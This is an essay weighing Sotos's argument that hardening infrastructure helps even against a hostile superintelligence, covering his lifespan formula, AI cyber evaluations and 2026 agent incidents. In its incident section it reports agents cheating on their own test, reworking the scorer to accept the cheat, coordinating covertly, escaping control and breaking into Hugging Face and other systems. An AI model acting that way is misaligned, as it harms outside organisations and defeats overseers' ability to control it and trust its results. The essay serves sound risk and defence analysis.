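# Protecting food, water, energy and information systems against a superintelligence: the case for it and its limits

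## The argument and its terms

A superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is a hypothetical intellect that far outperforms human beings in nearly every field people care about. The idea is older than his definition. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, and could therefore design machines better than itself. Most writers on the danger of such a machine have concentrated on what goals it would have and whether anyone could control it. Another approach is to examine the systems that bring people food, water, energy and information, which a hostile controller could turn against them. If a harmful superintelligence appeared, would having made those systems harder to misuse still help?

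Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, argued that it would. John Sotos is a physician with a master's degree in AI and a retired US Air Force colonel, and he notes that his views are not necessarily those of the Department of Defense. The paper is a preprint, posted online without journal review. Most of it concerns engineered pandemics. He gives the four systems above only a few lines, observing that many of them connect to the global internet without the kind of safeguards that the United States has spent decades building around its nuclear weapons. He also calls it debatable whether civilisation would fail without internet-connected systems, since people managed satisfactorily in 1995. His argument is therefore general, and applying it to a power grid or a water supply takes evidence that he does not provide.

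### The view that defence is futile

Sotos argues against the view that work on protecting infrastructure from a superintelligence would be wasted because it would be so much cleverer than its opponents that it would foresee and evade every defence they devised. He takes that view's premise from Bostrom, along with a comparison between humans and beetles.

In the book, Bostrom suggests the comparison tentatively, writing that it "might be closer to the mark" to think of the machine as smart in the way that an average person is smart compared with a beetle or a worm, rather than the way a scientific genius is smart compared with an average person. Reason's review of the book, *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, repeats the comparison without any qualification. Sotos qualifies it with "perhaps".

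The beetle comparison alone does not show that defence is futile. Bostrom makes a fuller case in a chapter on six "cognitive superpowers": improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. A better password policy seems unlikely to help much against an opponent that can out-hack everyone else combined.

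Bostrom doubts that an AI's surroundings make a difference to whether it gains power. He mentions drones, automated laboratories and electronic payment systems as things it might acquire along the way, and he allows that advances in cybersecurity might make them harder to acquire. But "a superintelligence's power resides in its brain, not its hands", he writes, and he thinks one pliable human accomplice would probably be enough to complete its preparations.

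That is close to the view Sotos attacks, but Sotos adds the last step himself. He writes that after reading Bostrom "one may believe" that strengthening anything is pointless, because the machine will evade all defences. Bostrom's most categorical statement, in the extract published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, is that any attempt to stop an AI will fail if it already has a decisive strategic advantage. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his argument, gives his definition of that phrase as a technological lead sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom adds that an AI without such a lead might hide its intentions until it had grown strong enough. So even on his account there can be a period in which the machine is already dangerous but might still be stopped. His disagreement with Sotos is largely about what people could do in that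 period, and whether they would know they were in it.

A more basic doubt also concerns whether greater intelligence brings greater power. Bostrom attributes humanity's dominance over other animals to a slight expansion of its mental faculties. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, objects that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had no such effect. A superintelligence might be to us as a man is to a mouse, but Davis asks what follows if it is more like an elephant, which has a much bigger brain than a mouse but does not rule it.

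### Central systems and peripheral systems

Sotos starts from the observation that if an intelligence can neither communicate nor move anything, it cannot affect anyone, whatever its abilities or intentions. He sets aside the electricity it uses and the waste it produces. He borrows two medical terms for being cut off in this way: "locked-in", which describes patients who are conscious but almost wholly paralysed, and "de-efferented", which means that outgoing nerve signals no longer reach their destination.

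From this Sotos draws the distinction that the rest of his argument depends on. A *central system* is whatever makes the decisions, which can be a human, a human working with software, or a machine intelligence. A *peripheral system* is whatever the central system acts through to change the world. When someone drives to work, the driver is the central system and the car is the peripheral system. Sotos says readers may think of these as agents and tools, but he prefers his own terms because they emphasise the flow of information. A central system can have several peripheral systems or none, and a newly arrived superintelligence would at first have only those that already exist.

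He counts words among the peripheral systems for two reasons. The first is that loss of speech is part of locked-in syndrome, so a patient who could talk freely would not be locked in. The second is that words change the physical world through the people who hear them. His example is *Common Sense*, the pamphlet by Thomas Paine that helped to set off the American Revolution in 1776, and he adds that words have helped along every war in history. An everyday case would be a telephone caller who persuades a pensioner to transfer her savings without ever touching the money himself.

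If words did not count, a computer that could only print text on a screen would be considered isolated, and the opening observation would suggest far more safety than there is. Because they do count, Sotos can agree with Bostrom that an AI might persuade a person to act physically on its behalf. Anyone who wants to protect peripheral systems therefore has to consider what people can be led to believe, as well as pumps and computers.

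Sotos places nearly all of the danger on the peripheral side. Some of his examples have no intelligence at the centre, such as an asteroid the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, or the smallpox virus, which brought down the Aztec civilisation. His better-known kind of example is human. Joseph Stalin's brain was not superintelligent, but because he directed the Soviet state security apparatus, he could kill a million people in 1937 and 1938, two years without a war, which he could not have done with the same brain in Switzerland. Sotos takes the figure from Michael Ellman's work on Soviet repression statistics.

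The comparison holds the brain fixed and varies what the brain controls, which shows clearly that the same intentions can do far more damage in one setting than in another. It leaves open how quickly a much more capable brain in Switzerland could build or capture an apparatus of its own. Someone who agrees with Bostrom that power resides in the brain will say this is the only question that matters. Sotos answers it later in his paper with remarks about physical delay, which do not depend on the Stalin example.

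Sotos uses *savant software* to mean a program that greatly exceeds human performance in only one or a few domains. Examples include a pocket calculator and a program that predicts how proteins fold, which is vastly more complicated but just as narrow. A savant need not decide anything by itself. Sotos is concerned with a person and a savant together, because the pair combines general human judgement with superhuman ability at a particular task. Such pairs already exist, and he treats them as central systems in their own right.

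### Misuse potential, hardening and resilience

Sotos says a robust approach assumes the worst about the central system and limits what the peripheral systems can do. A Stalin-like superintelligence would then be surrounded by systems with a "misuse potential more like Switzerland than the Soviet Union". He does not define *misuse potential*, but it most naturally means the worst harm that a peripheral system can do when a hostile central system directs it. A lorry and a bicycle may deliver the same parcels, but the lorry has the higher misuse potential, however its present driver usually behaves, because a driver who wanted to hurt people could hurt many more of them with it.

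"Hostile" here implies nothing about a machine's psychology. Sotos uses "malevolent" to mean only harmful, and he points out that something as ordinary as a badly specified goal could make a machine appear malicious.

*Hardening* means changing a peripheral system so that its misuse potential falls, whoever controls it. For example, a mechanical cut-out on a household water heater stops the water from getting hot enough to scald, whether a careless child or a malicious guest has turned the dial. Hardening appeals to people worried about superintelligence because it does not require them to understand the superintelligence.

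*Resilience* is a society's ability to keep people alive and recover when a system has failed or someone has shut it down. A family with bottled water and tinned food can eat and drink during a power cut, though the supplies do nothing to prevent one. Resilience also matters because one possible response to an AI system that is out of control is an emergency shutdown, which means deliberately switching off data centres, networks or power. A society that cannot live without those things for a week will hesitate to switch them off.

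Sotos writes of strengthening peripheral systems against misuse and of limiting the tools available to a superintelligence. Both phrases describe hardening, though he uses neither that word nor "resilience". He writes little about resilience in the sense of keeping supplies in reserve, such as food in a kitchen cupboard, so the case for such reserves has to come from other sources.

### A strong claim and a modest one

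Sotos makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The stronger one, stated in his title and abstract, is that concerns about superintelligence are "at most secondary, and possibly superfluous". He reasons that for any given peripheral system, each threat involving a superintelligence has a counterpart, arising no later, in which humans use savant software to the same end. Bostrom, for example, imagines a superintelligence that designs a plague and recruits human accomplices to make it. Sotos finds the scenario consistent but thinks it misguided to worry about it today, when malevolent humans with specialised software are the nearer danger. He argues that if many people can already end civilisation, one more actor with that ability adds little risk, and he gives a formula for the increase. He also calls the concern with superintelligence harmful because it distracts attention from more urgent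 threats.

He makes his modest claim in a short section headed "Mistaken Hopelessness": hardening is worthwhile even against a superintelligence, because it may succeed. He is responding to the despair described above, which he considers both wrong and dangerous, since it could lead to inaction at a critical moment.

The modest claim can be true even if the strong one is false. If Sotos has badly overestimated the number of people able to end civilisation, and superintelligence is the greatest danger humanity faces, the strong claim is false. The modest claim could still hold, because it depends on whether a superintelligence would need time to get what it wanted and whether people could use that time. If anything, a reader who fears superintelligence more than Sotos does has a greater stake in his being right about hardening. The strong claim could also be true without the modest one, since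 hardening might be useless against a superintelligence while human misuse remained the larger and nearer risk.

The two claims would justify some of the same spending, so readers may treat evidence for one as evidence for the other. They can avoid much confusion about the paper by checking each time which claim is being discussed.

### The premises of the modest claim

Sotos gives his reasons in a few paragraphs and does not number them. Separated out, they are these:

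1. Hardening pays even if no superintelligence ever comes. One may never appear, for whatever reason, whereas humans with savant software exist now and can misuse the same systems.
2. A superintelligence need not see everything. By definition it greatly outperforms humans, and that falls short of knowing all there is to know.
3. It need not be invulnerable from the start. A machine might become superintelligent within minutes and still be, for a while, something that people could stop.
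4. Its plan may need things that take time to obtain. One of Sotos's examples is a plan that requires radio transmitters every thousand feet across the world, which no amount of brilliance would bring into being at once. He calls the resulting delay a vulnerability window.
5. Humans can use that time. What they have prepared beforehand may frustrate the plan before the machine has the physical means to complete it.

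The first premise is enough to justify some hardening, but it doesn't establish whether hardening would work against a superintelligence. Sotos needs the other four premises for that. The fourth explains how the third could be true, since a machine that is still waiting for equipment is not yet out of reach. The fifth connects the delay to human action; without it, nobody would do anything useful during the delay.

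Sotos uses snakes to support the general idea that a better brain does not make its owner safe. Snakes have tiny brains, but every year they bite five million people and kill a hundred thousand of them.

Nearly all the premises about the machine are claims about what *may* happen or what *need not* happen. They are hard to refute outright, because an opponent would have to show that a superintelligence must foresee everything, or that none of its possible plans could involve waiting. But they show only that hardening might work against a superintelligence. They don't establish whether the chance is one in two or one in a thousand, which a reader deciding how much to spend on hardening will want to know.

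## The case that does not depend on superintelligence

The first premise of Sotos's modest claim is that hostile people with specialised software already exist and can misuse the same systems a superintelligence would misuse. This is the only premise of the claim that can be tested against events so far.

Sotos argues that scholars who ask what harm a superintelligence could do are neglecting "a far more pressing question", which is what a malevolent person could do with a machine savant. He answers that this depends on the peripheral system. He also thinks planners have to assume the worst of the person, because clever people can become malevolent or ill, and someone who excels in one field can still be a complete moral failure.

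He lays out a timeline of threats to civilisation, arranged by the kind of central system that existed when each threat appeared. He places nuclear weapons, engineered plagues and climate change in the column for humans with present-day software. The same column includes what he calls "systems denial", the possible inability of today's civilisation to function without internet-connected systems, which is the entry most relevant to food, water, energy and information. His examples are the attacks that paralysed the shipping company Maersk in 2017 and the American fuel carrier Colonial Pipeline in 2021. People carried out both with ordinary malicious software. He assumes that humans with better software could also build killer robots and runaway nanotechnology, if anyone can. He reserves only "new inventions" for a superintelligence.

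The claim therefore covers peripheral systems that already exist or that people could build. Sotos thinks the exception for new inventions matters little, since a superintelligence trying to kill people would not need to invent a weapon if we had left existing ones ready for use. That holds only if the existing weapons suit its purpose, and nuclear war might not suit a machine that needed a working power grid.

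He also says only that a human with a savant poses a "similar" threat. Two central systems can threaten the same harm with very different chances of success. For example, a person who might one day cause a blackout isn't the same threat as a machine that would cause one on its first attempt.

### Whether savant software has to come first

Sotos goes further and argues that the human threat must arrive before a superintelligence does. A superintelligence has to excel in all domains of interest, including biotechnology, so he reasons that very capable biotechnology software is a necessary component and must exist first.

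The definition doesn't support that much. If every superintelligence greatly exceeds humans at biotechnology, then software with that skill must exist by the time the first superintelligence does, but it need not exist any earlier. Abilities that grow out of one general ability may arrive together, just as a child who learns to read can soon read both recipes and maps. And if the skill exists only inside a larger system, a terrorist could not run it as a separate program.

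A smaller problem is that Sotos drops a word from Bostrom's definition when he makes this argument. The definition says "virtually all" domains, and Sotos's own drawing of a superintelligence shows it ahead of humans in 17 domains out of 20. Biotechnology could in principle be one of the other three, though it would be odd for a machine with so many superhuman abilities to be bad at biology.

The length of the interval between savants and superintelligence matters more than their order. In the caption to his timeline, Sotos says that nobody knows how long the future period of humans with savants will last. Elsewhere he imagines a machine becoming superintelligent in minutes. If superintelligence followed the first savant within hours, the savant's earlier arrival would not help anyone prepare.

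The modest claim depends only on dangerous combinations of people and software existing now. In the five years since Sotos published in August 2021, software has become much more capable, but none of it meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. So there has been an interval before superintelligence, whether or not the definition implies that there had to be one.

The software of that period doesn't fit his categories very well. The systems of most concern in 2026 are general-purpose language models, which draft letters and answer medical questions as well as write code. They are too broad to be savants and too uneven to be superintelligences. Someone defending a hospital's computers has little reason to care about the label, but "savant" suggests a tool that waits for a human to use it, so how well the label fits affects how reassuring it should be.

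### What AI systems have done so far

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests how well AI models can attack computer networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control, that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of that model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also reported the first completion of another simulation, focused on the kind of computers that run industrial equipment.

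| Model | Company network | Industrial network |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No completions; 16 of 32 steps on average | None reported |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 attempts; 22 of 32 steps on average | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | None reported |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

These were easy targets in some respects. The testers told the models to attack and gave them network access at the start. Nobody was defending the network, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI says it therefore cannot be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. I don't find that very reassuring, since it means that two companies had reached the same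 level.

Hostile people would also need to get hold of such models. Companies can monitor and cut off users of the models they run, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that the best open-weight models performed like the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. One full-length run at the company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, and an estimated $46 with the strongest open model, GLM-5.2. AISI warns that the gap may not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview. If it did, the abilities AISI measured in April would have been available to anyone by about November.

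In the best-documented incident, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No hostile person was involved. An agent here is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the agents as having escaped OpenAI's control.

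Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, from the technology site noze, reports METR's finding that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 of them took part in the attack.

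According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, the agents found a general way to cheat on their own test within four hours, then spent days working on ways to make the scoring program accept the cheating. The investigators concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. This supports hardening, since Hugging Face needed protection from software that was neither superintelligent nor directed by a criminal. It does not fit Sotos's human-plus-savant pair well, because the people involved had not asked for the attack.

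Other incidents involving agents were less dramatic. In September, The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reported that an agent had reached non-public files through a statistics website belonging to Australia's public health insurance scheme. Investigators found no patient records among the files. In October, India's national cyber-response agency said that agents under test had reached confidential data at Indian organisations, and that criminals had separately abused agent software, according to The Hacker News' *CERT-In Warns AI Agents Accessed Sensitive Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026). Britain's AISI also disclosed that agents in one of its own routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

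Cases closer to Sotos's pair came at the end of the year. In November, Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had set up agents to find weaknesses in software and work out how to exploit them without further human help. The hackers attacked French media, entertainment and education websites. The Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026), relaying a report by Politico, says this was probably the first fully automated cyberattack. It acknowledges that the Hugging Face break-in was also autonomous, so "first" means the first with a deliberate criminal aim. In December, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reported that the AI search company Perplexity had blocked an autonomous agent seeking its cloud credentials, and that related attacks had obtained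 credentials at two other companies.

So the premise holds for computer systems, at least against weakly defended targets. The harm in these cases was intrusions and stolen or exposed data, far short of the collapse of civilisation that Sotos writes about. None of these accounts describes an agent cutting off food, water or power.

### A trial in a biology laboratory

Success at hacking is weak evidence that software can help people in a laboratory, which matters for the engineered pandemics that Sotos fears. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of the time. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in summer 2025, on five tasks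 that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). This is evidence against the expectation that the models would turn beginners into virologists. The models often supplied wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

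But the trial had only nine successes in total, too few to detect a moderate effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a large reduction to more than a doubling. In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval for that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, also includes no effect. The group with models got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The models seem to have helped beginners modestly, but rarely enough for them to finish.

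The trial used models from mid-2025. AISI's results show how much models' hacking skills improved over the following year, but the trial can't show whether their skills in biology improved similarly. It also tested beginners with chatbots, whereas Sotos worries at least as much about trained biologists with specialised design software. His premise is therefore better supported for information systems than for engineered plagues. This is a bigger problem for his paper than for the case for hardening the four systems considered here.

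### Defending systems without settling the argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, recommend stronger defences around the systems that AI could be used to attack. This is close to Sotos's recommendation, although Sotos accepts the concept of superintelligence and they do not. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and that superintelligence as people usually picture it is an incoherent idea.

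Narayanan and Kapoor start from misuse. Whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. For example, a request for a persuasive email could come from someone advertising shoes or someone trying to steal an employee's password. A model that refuses every suspicious request is useless for honest work, but if developers don't make it do so, criminals can divide a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put the main defences "downstream", where an attack would do its damage. These include mail filters, browser warnings and staff training against fraudulent email, and control over dangerous materials and equipment against biological weapons.

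They say the same defences would help against a misaligned AI, one that acts against the intentions of its developer or user. Their reasoning here is much like Sotos's.

They also argue that nobody has a sound basis for putting a probability on an AI catastrophe, because there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They therefore want governments to prefer policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Early-warning systems and defences against known risks are "no regret" measures by this test. They call the overall approach resilience, using the word to cover making harm less likely as well as keeping people alive after a failure.

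The Knight First Amendment Institute's later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argues that there is reason to hurry even if AI spreads slowly. An attacker doesn't have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator before using a new model, so attacks can spread much faster than productive uses. The essay names schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as under-defended. Restricting access to powerful models would, according to the essay, gain a few months at most, which roughly matches AISI's estimate for open-weight models.

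The incidents of 2026 weaken one of Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurances about misalignment. They argued in the original essay that organisations will not give an AI system access to important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. The agents that reached Hugging Face and the Medicare website had access that nobody had given them. The essay's forecast therefore looks too optimistic, though the incidents strengthen its advice about downstream defences.

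A reader can also reject their forecast but accept their advice. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that their policy conclusions may be correct because AI is *not* normal. If attackers are about to become much more capable, society can't safely slow down its defences. People who disagree about most other questions in this debate can therefore support some of the same spending.

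### The much stronger adversary

A town should harden its waterworks if doing so costs less than the losses it is expected to prevent from attacks by people using present-day software. This calculation doesn't involve superintelligence, so someone who thinks superintelligence is nonsense can accept it. For the same reason, the town can't use it to judge whether the money has bought any protection against a superintelligence.

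Defences built against lesser threats might not work against a superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take the danger from terrorists with AI seriously, but suggest that if only one country had a superintelligence, its rivals might be as helpless against it as the Aztecs were against the Spanish invaders. Sotos attributes the Aztecs' defeat to smallpox, but on either account, what they had built to fight their neighbours did not save them.

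Much ordinary security depends on the attacker's limitations. A mail filter catches fraud because most fraudsters write messages that resemble earlier frauds, and an alarm works if the intruder doesn't know about it or can't get past it. A far more capable attacker might not have these limitations. A mechanical cut-out on a water heater, by contrast, responds to the water's temperature, however clever whoever turned the dial may be. The argument from human misuse justifies both kinds of protection without distinguishing between them, but it doesn't justify paying for extra protection that would be useful only against a superintelligence.

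Some defences against criminals might make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this about one group of their own proposals, which includes releasing open models and making AI widely available for defence. They think these measures would help if AI is a normal technology, but recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. A town that installs a safer pump doesn't face this trade-off.

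## How much risk a superintelligence adds: Sotos's arithmetic

Sotos makes the strong claim that a superintelligence would add little to the danger people already pose. To support it, he counts a newly arrived superintelligence as one more actor able to end civilisation, then calculates how much this addition shortens civilisation's likely lifespan.

### A formula for how long civilisation lasts

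Sotos (2017) devised the formula in a preprint, later published in a journal as *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019). He was trying to answer the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in a universe with so many stars. He suggested that if biotechnology gives thousands or millions of individuals the power to end their civilisation, nearly all civilisations may end before they settle other stars.

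Suppose that N people or machines are each able to end civilisation, that they act independently, and that each has the same probability P of doing it in any given year. The chance that a particular one of them doesn't do it this year is 1 − P. The chance that none of them does is (1 − P)^N, and the chance that civilisation lasts y years is (1 − P)^(N × y). The median lifespan is the value of y at which that chance has fallen to one half. Taking logarithms gives:

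median lifespan in years = ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P))

When P is small, ln(1 − P) is almost exactly −P, so the median is roughly 0.69 divided by N × P. This means a thousand people who each have a one-in-a-million chance are about as dangerous as one person with a one-in-a-thousand chance.

In Sotos's main example, 3,000 molecular biologists know how to collapse civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. Civilisation's median lifespan is then 231 years, with a 10 per cent chance of collapse within 35 years and a 25 per cent chance of surviving beyond 462.

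A superintelligence with the same P as the biologists would be the 3,001st entry on the list and would shorten the median by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median would be 23 years, and the superintelligence would shorten it by less than 7 hours.

### Why the loss shrinks so quickly

According to Sotos, the loss of lifespan is ln(0.5) / (N × (N + 1) × ln(1 − P)). It falls roughly with the square of N, so ten times as many biologists make it about a hundred times smaller. One factor of N arises because the newcomer makes up a smaller share of the total danger, and the other because a civilisation with more people able to end it has less time left to lose. As a proportion of the remaining lifespan, the loss becomes only about ten times smaller.

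Sotos calls a related limit the ceiling effect. A probability can't exceed 1, so if people already have a 99 per cent chance of ending civilisation in the next 20 years, a hostile superintelligence can add at most one percentage point to the risk over that period.

The 99 per cent figure is Sotos's own illustration, based on 3,000 "morally unconstrained" biologists, and it assumes much more dangerous people than his main example does. If each biologist had a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation each year, the chance that civilisation would end within 20 years would be only 6 per cent, so a superintelligence could add up to 94 percentage points. To reach 99 per cent, each biologist would have to be about 77 times as dangerous.

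### A machine more dangerous than a biologist

A superintelligence that wanted to end civilisation would presumably have a better chance of doing it than a biologist picked at random. Sotos accounts for such differences by counting someone with three times the usual P, for example, as three people with the usual P. This conversion relies on the approximation for small P, so he restricts it to cases where nobody's P exceeds about 0.1, where the error is about 5 per cent.

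Sotos first considers a machine 100 times as dangerous as a biologist. Its arrival would be equivalent to adding 100 biologists to an existing 3,000, which he describes as "hardly a newsworthy event". But it would shorten the median by about seven years, compared with 28 days for one more biologist.

Sotos then considers a machine with a yearly probability of 0.05, which he means as a generous allowance for people who fear superintelligence. The machine counts as 50,000 biologists. He doesn't work out medians for this case and says only that a world with 50,000 such people is more immediate and more probable than software that wants to kill everyone. That may be true, but it doesn't settle how much risk the machine would add if it did arrive.

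Under Sotos's formula, the machine adds substantial risk. Adding one machine at 0.05 to 3,000 biologists cuts the median lifespan from 231 years to about 12.8, a reduction of 94 per cent.

Sotos makes a similar calculation about rich people later in the paper. He counts 2,755 people and families with at least a billion dollars, which he supposes might be enough to pay for an engineered plague. If each has a one-in-a-million chance per year, the median is 251 years. If just one of them instead has a 15 per cent chance per year, the median falls to 4.2 years. He wants to show how dangerous a single determined billionaire could be, but the formula gives the same result for a machine with the same probability.

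The table shows the median lifespan in years for different numbers of people, with a probability of one in a million for each person. The figures for a machine are new calculations using Sotos's formula, not his own.

| People able to end civilisation | No superintelligence | Machine at 0.05 a year | Machine at 0.005 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2,310 | 13.4 | 130 |
| 3,000 | 231 | 12.8 | 87 |
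| 30,000 | 23 | 8.5 | 20 |
| 180,000 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

The last row uses Sotos's highest estimate of the number of people with the relevant skills. (He gives the median lifespan as 3.8 years; it is 3.85.) Even then, the machine shortens the median by about ten months, or 22 per cent. Its effect would fall below 10 per cent only if N were above about 460,000, and civilisation's median lifespan would then be 18 months or less even without the machine.

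Sotos might accept that. He thinks one in a million is probably too low, and he calls the result for 180,000 people "nightmare enough". But a civilisation with a median lifespan of 18 months would have had only about a one-in-ten chance of lasting the five years since he published. With 180,000 people at one in a million the chance would have been about 41 per cent, so our survival hardly counts against that estimate. (Nobody would be here to notice if things had gone the other way, so survival is weaker evidence than it looks.)

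### What hardening would have to change

Suppose a very successful hardening programme cuts the number of people able to end civilisation from 3,000 to 300. Without a superintelligence, the median time until civilisation ends rises from 231 years to 2,310. If a superintelligence has a 0.05 probability of ending civilisation each year, the median rises from 12.8 years to 13.4, and removing the human threat altogether would raise it only to 13.5.

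If the same programme also cuts the machine's yearly chance of success from 0.05 to 0.005, civilisation's median lifespan rises to about 130 years. So once a hostile superintelligence exists, the value of hardening depends mostly on whether it makes the machine less likely to succeed. Keeping out criminals and fanatics would still be worthwhile, but it would have almost no effect on how long civilisation lasts.

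This reverses if the human threat is large enough. With 180,000 people, making the machine a tenth as dangerous raises the median from 3.0 years to 3.7, while cutting the number of people to a tenth raises it to 10.

A real safeguard would probably affect people and a machine by different amounts, and there is some theory about how. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) modelled whether the main danger of a biological attack comes from many weak actors or a few powerful ones. They assumed that an attacker must succeed at a series of independent steps, and that more power improves the chance of success at each. According to the abstract, the likely perpetrator of an attack is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. With fewer steps, weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

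A made-up example shows why. If an attack takes ten steps, an attacker with an even chance of completing each step will succeed about once in a thousand attempts, while one with a 90 per cent chance will succeed about once in three. If the attack takes only one step, the stronger attacker is less than twice as likely to succeed.

Sotos's calculation seems to have drawn no published reply. The closest thing to one is this model, which came out a year before his essay. It isn't about superintelligence, but it suggests that treating attackers as interchangeable can be badly wrong. That matters when choosing hardening, because an extra step that stops half of all human attackers might stop a very capable machine only one time in a hundred. To reach the figures in the table's last column, the hardening would have to stop the machine nine times in ten.

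### Where the inputs come from

Sotos offers no evidence for the probability of one in a million, but his values of N are based on counts. The figure of 180,000 is the number of people who wrote five or more scientific articles between 2008 and 2015 with "genetic techniques" as a major keyword. He presents this as a stand-in for sophisticated knowledge, which he admits has no clear definition.

He also counts the people who could pay for the work. If a plague cost $50 billion, about two dozen people and families could afford it; at $10 billion, 228 could. If each of two dozen people had a one-in-a-million chance per year of releasing one, civilisation would have a median lifespan of nearly 29,000 years, compared with under four years for the 180,000. The answers vary too much for anyone to use the formula to judge how worried to be until someone has better inputs.

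Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the human part more carefully. He estimated that about 89,000 people could engineer a dangerous virus, with a 90 per cent range from 23,000 to 405,000. Although that N is large, he put the yearly chance that an individual or very small group causes an epidemic at only 0.15 per cent, or roughly one in 60 million per capable person. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work, and their median estimate was 0.1 per cent.

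The epidemic in Righetti's model would kill around 2.5 million people, which is far short of the end of civilisation. Yet his yearly chance of this smaller disaster is about 110 times lower than the chance of civilisation ending implied by Sotos's 180,000 biologists. The two estimates don't measure quite the same thing, since Righetti leaves out governments and larger groups. His range is also wide, reaching 1.4 per cent a year. Still, his estimate is evidence that having many capable people doesn't by itself produce the enormous human risk that the "unimportance" conclusion depends on.

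An older doubt is whether disease could end civilisation at all. *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk* notes that the fossil record contains only one confirmed extinction of a mammal by disease, a rat on Christmas Island. Sotos replies to arguments of this kind that natural selection favours microbes that reproduce well, whereas a weapon-maker would select for something else. That is a fair reason not to rely on the fossil record, but it gives no reason to think that 3,000 people, or any other number, already know how to make a disease that could end civilisation.

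The machine's probability has an even weaker basis. Sotos starts from *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an informal poll of people at a conference in Oxford. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that superintelligent AI would kill at least a billion people before 2100. Sotos turns this into 5 per cent *a year*. If he had spread it evenly over the 92 years to 2100, the machine would add as much risk as about 560 biologists. Added to 3,000 real biologists, it would cut the median time to catastrophe from 231 years to 195.

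So Sotos is being generous, as he says, but perhaps less than it appears. The respondents were estimating the chance of a disaster from AI by 2100, allowing for the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence by then. P in the formula is the danger from a machine that already exists, which must be higher. Opinion has also moved since 2008. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, 48 per cent of respondents thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* on the If Anyone Builds It website. The site accompanies a book warning against building superintelligence, and the survey didn't ask for a yearly rate either.

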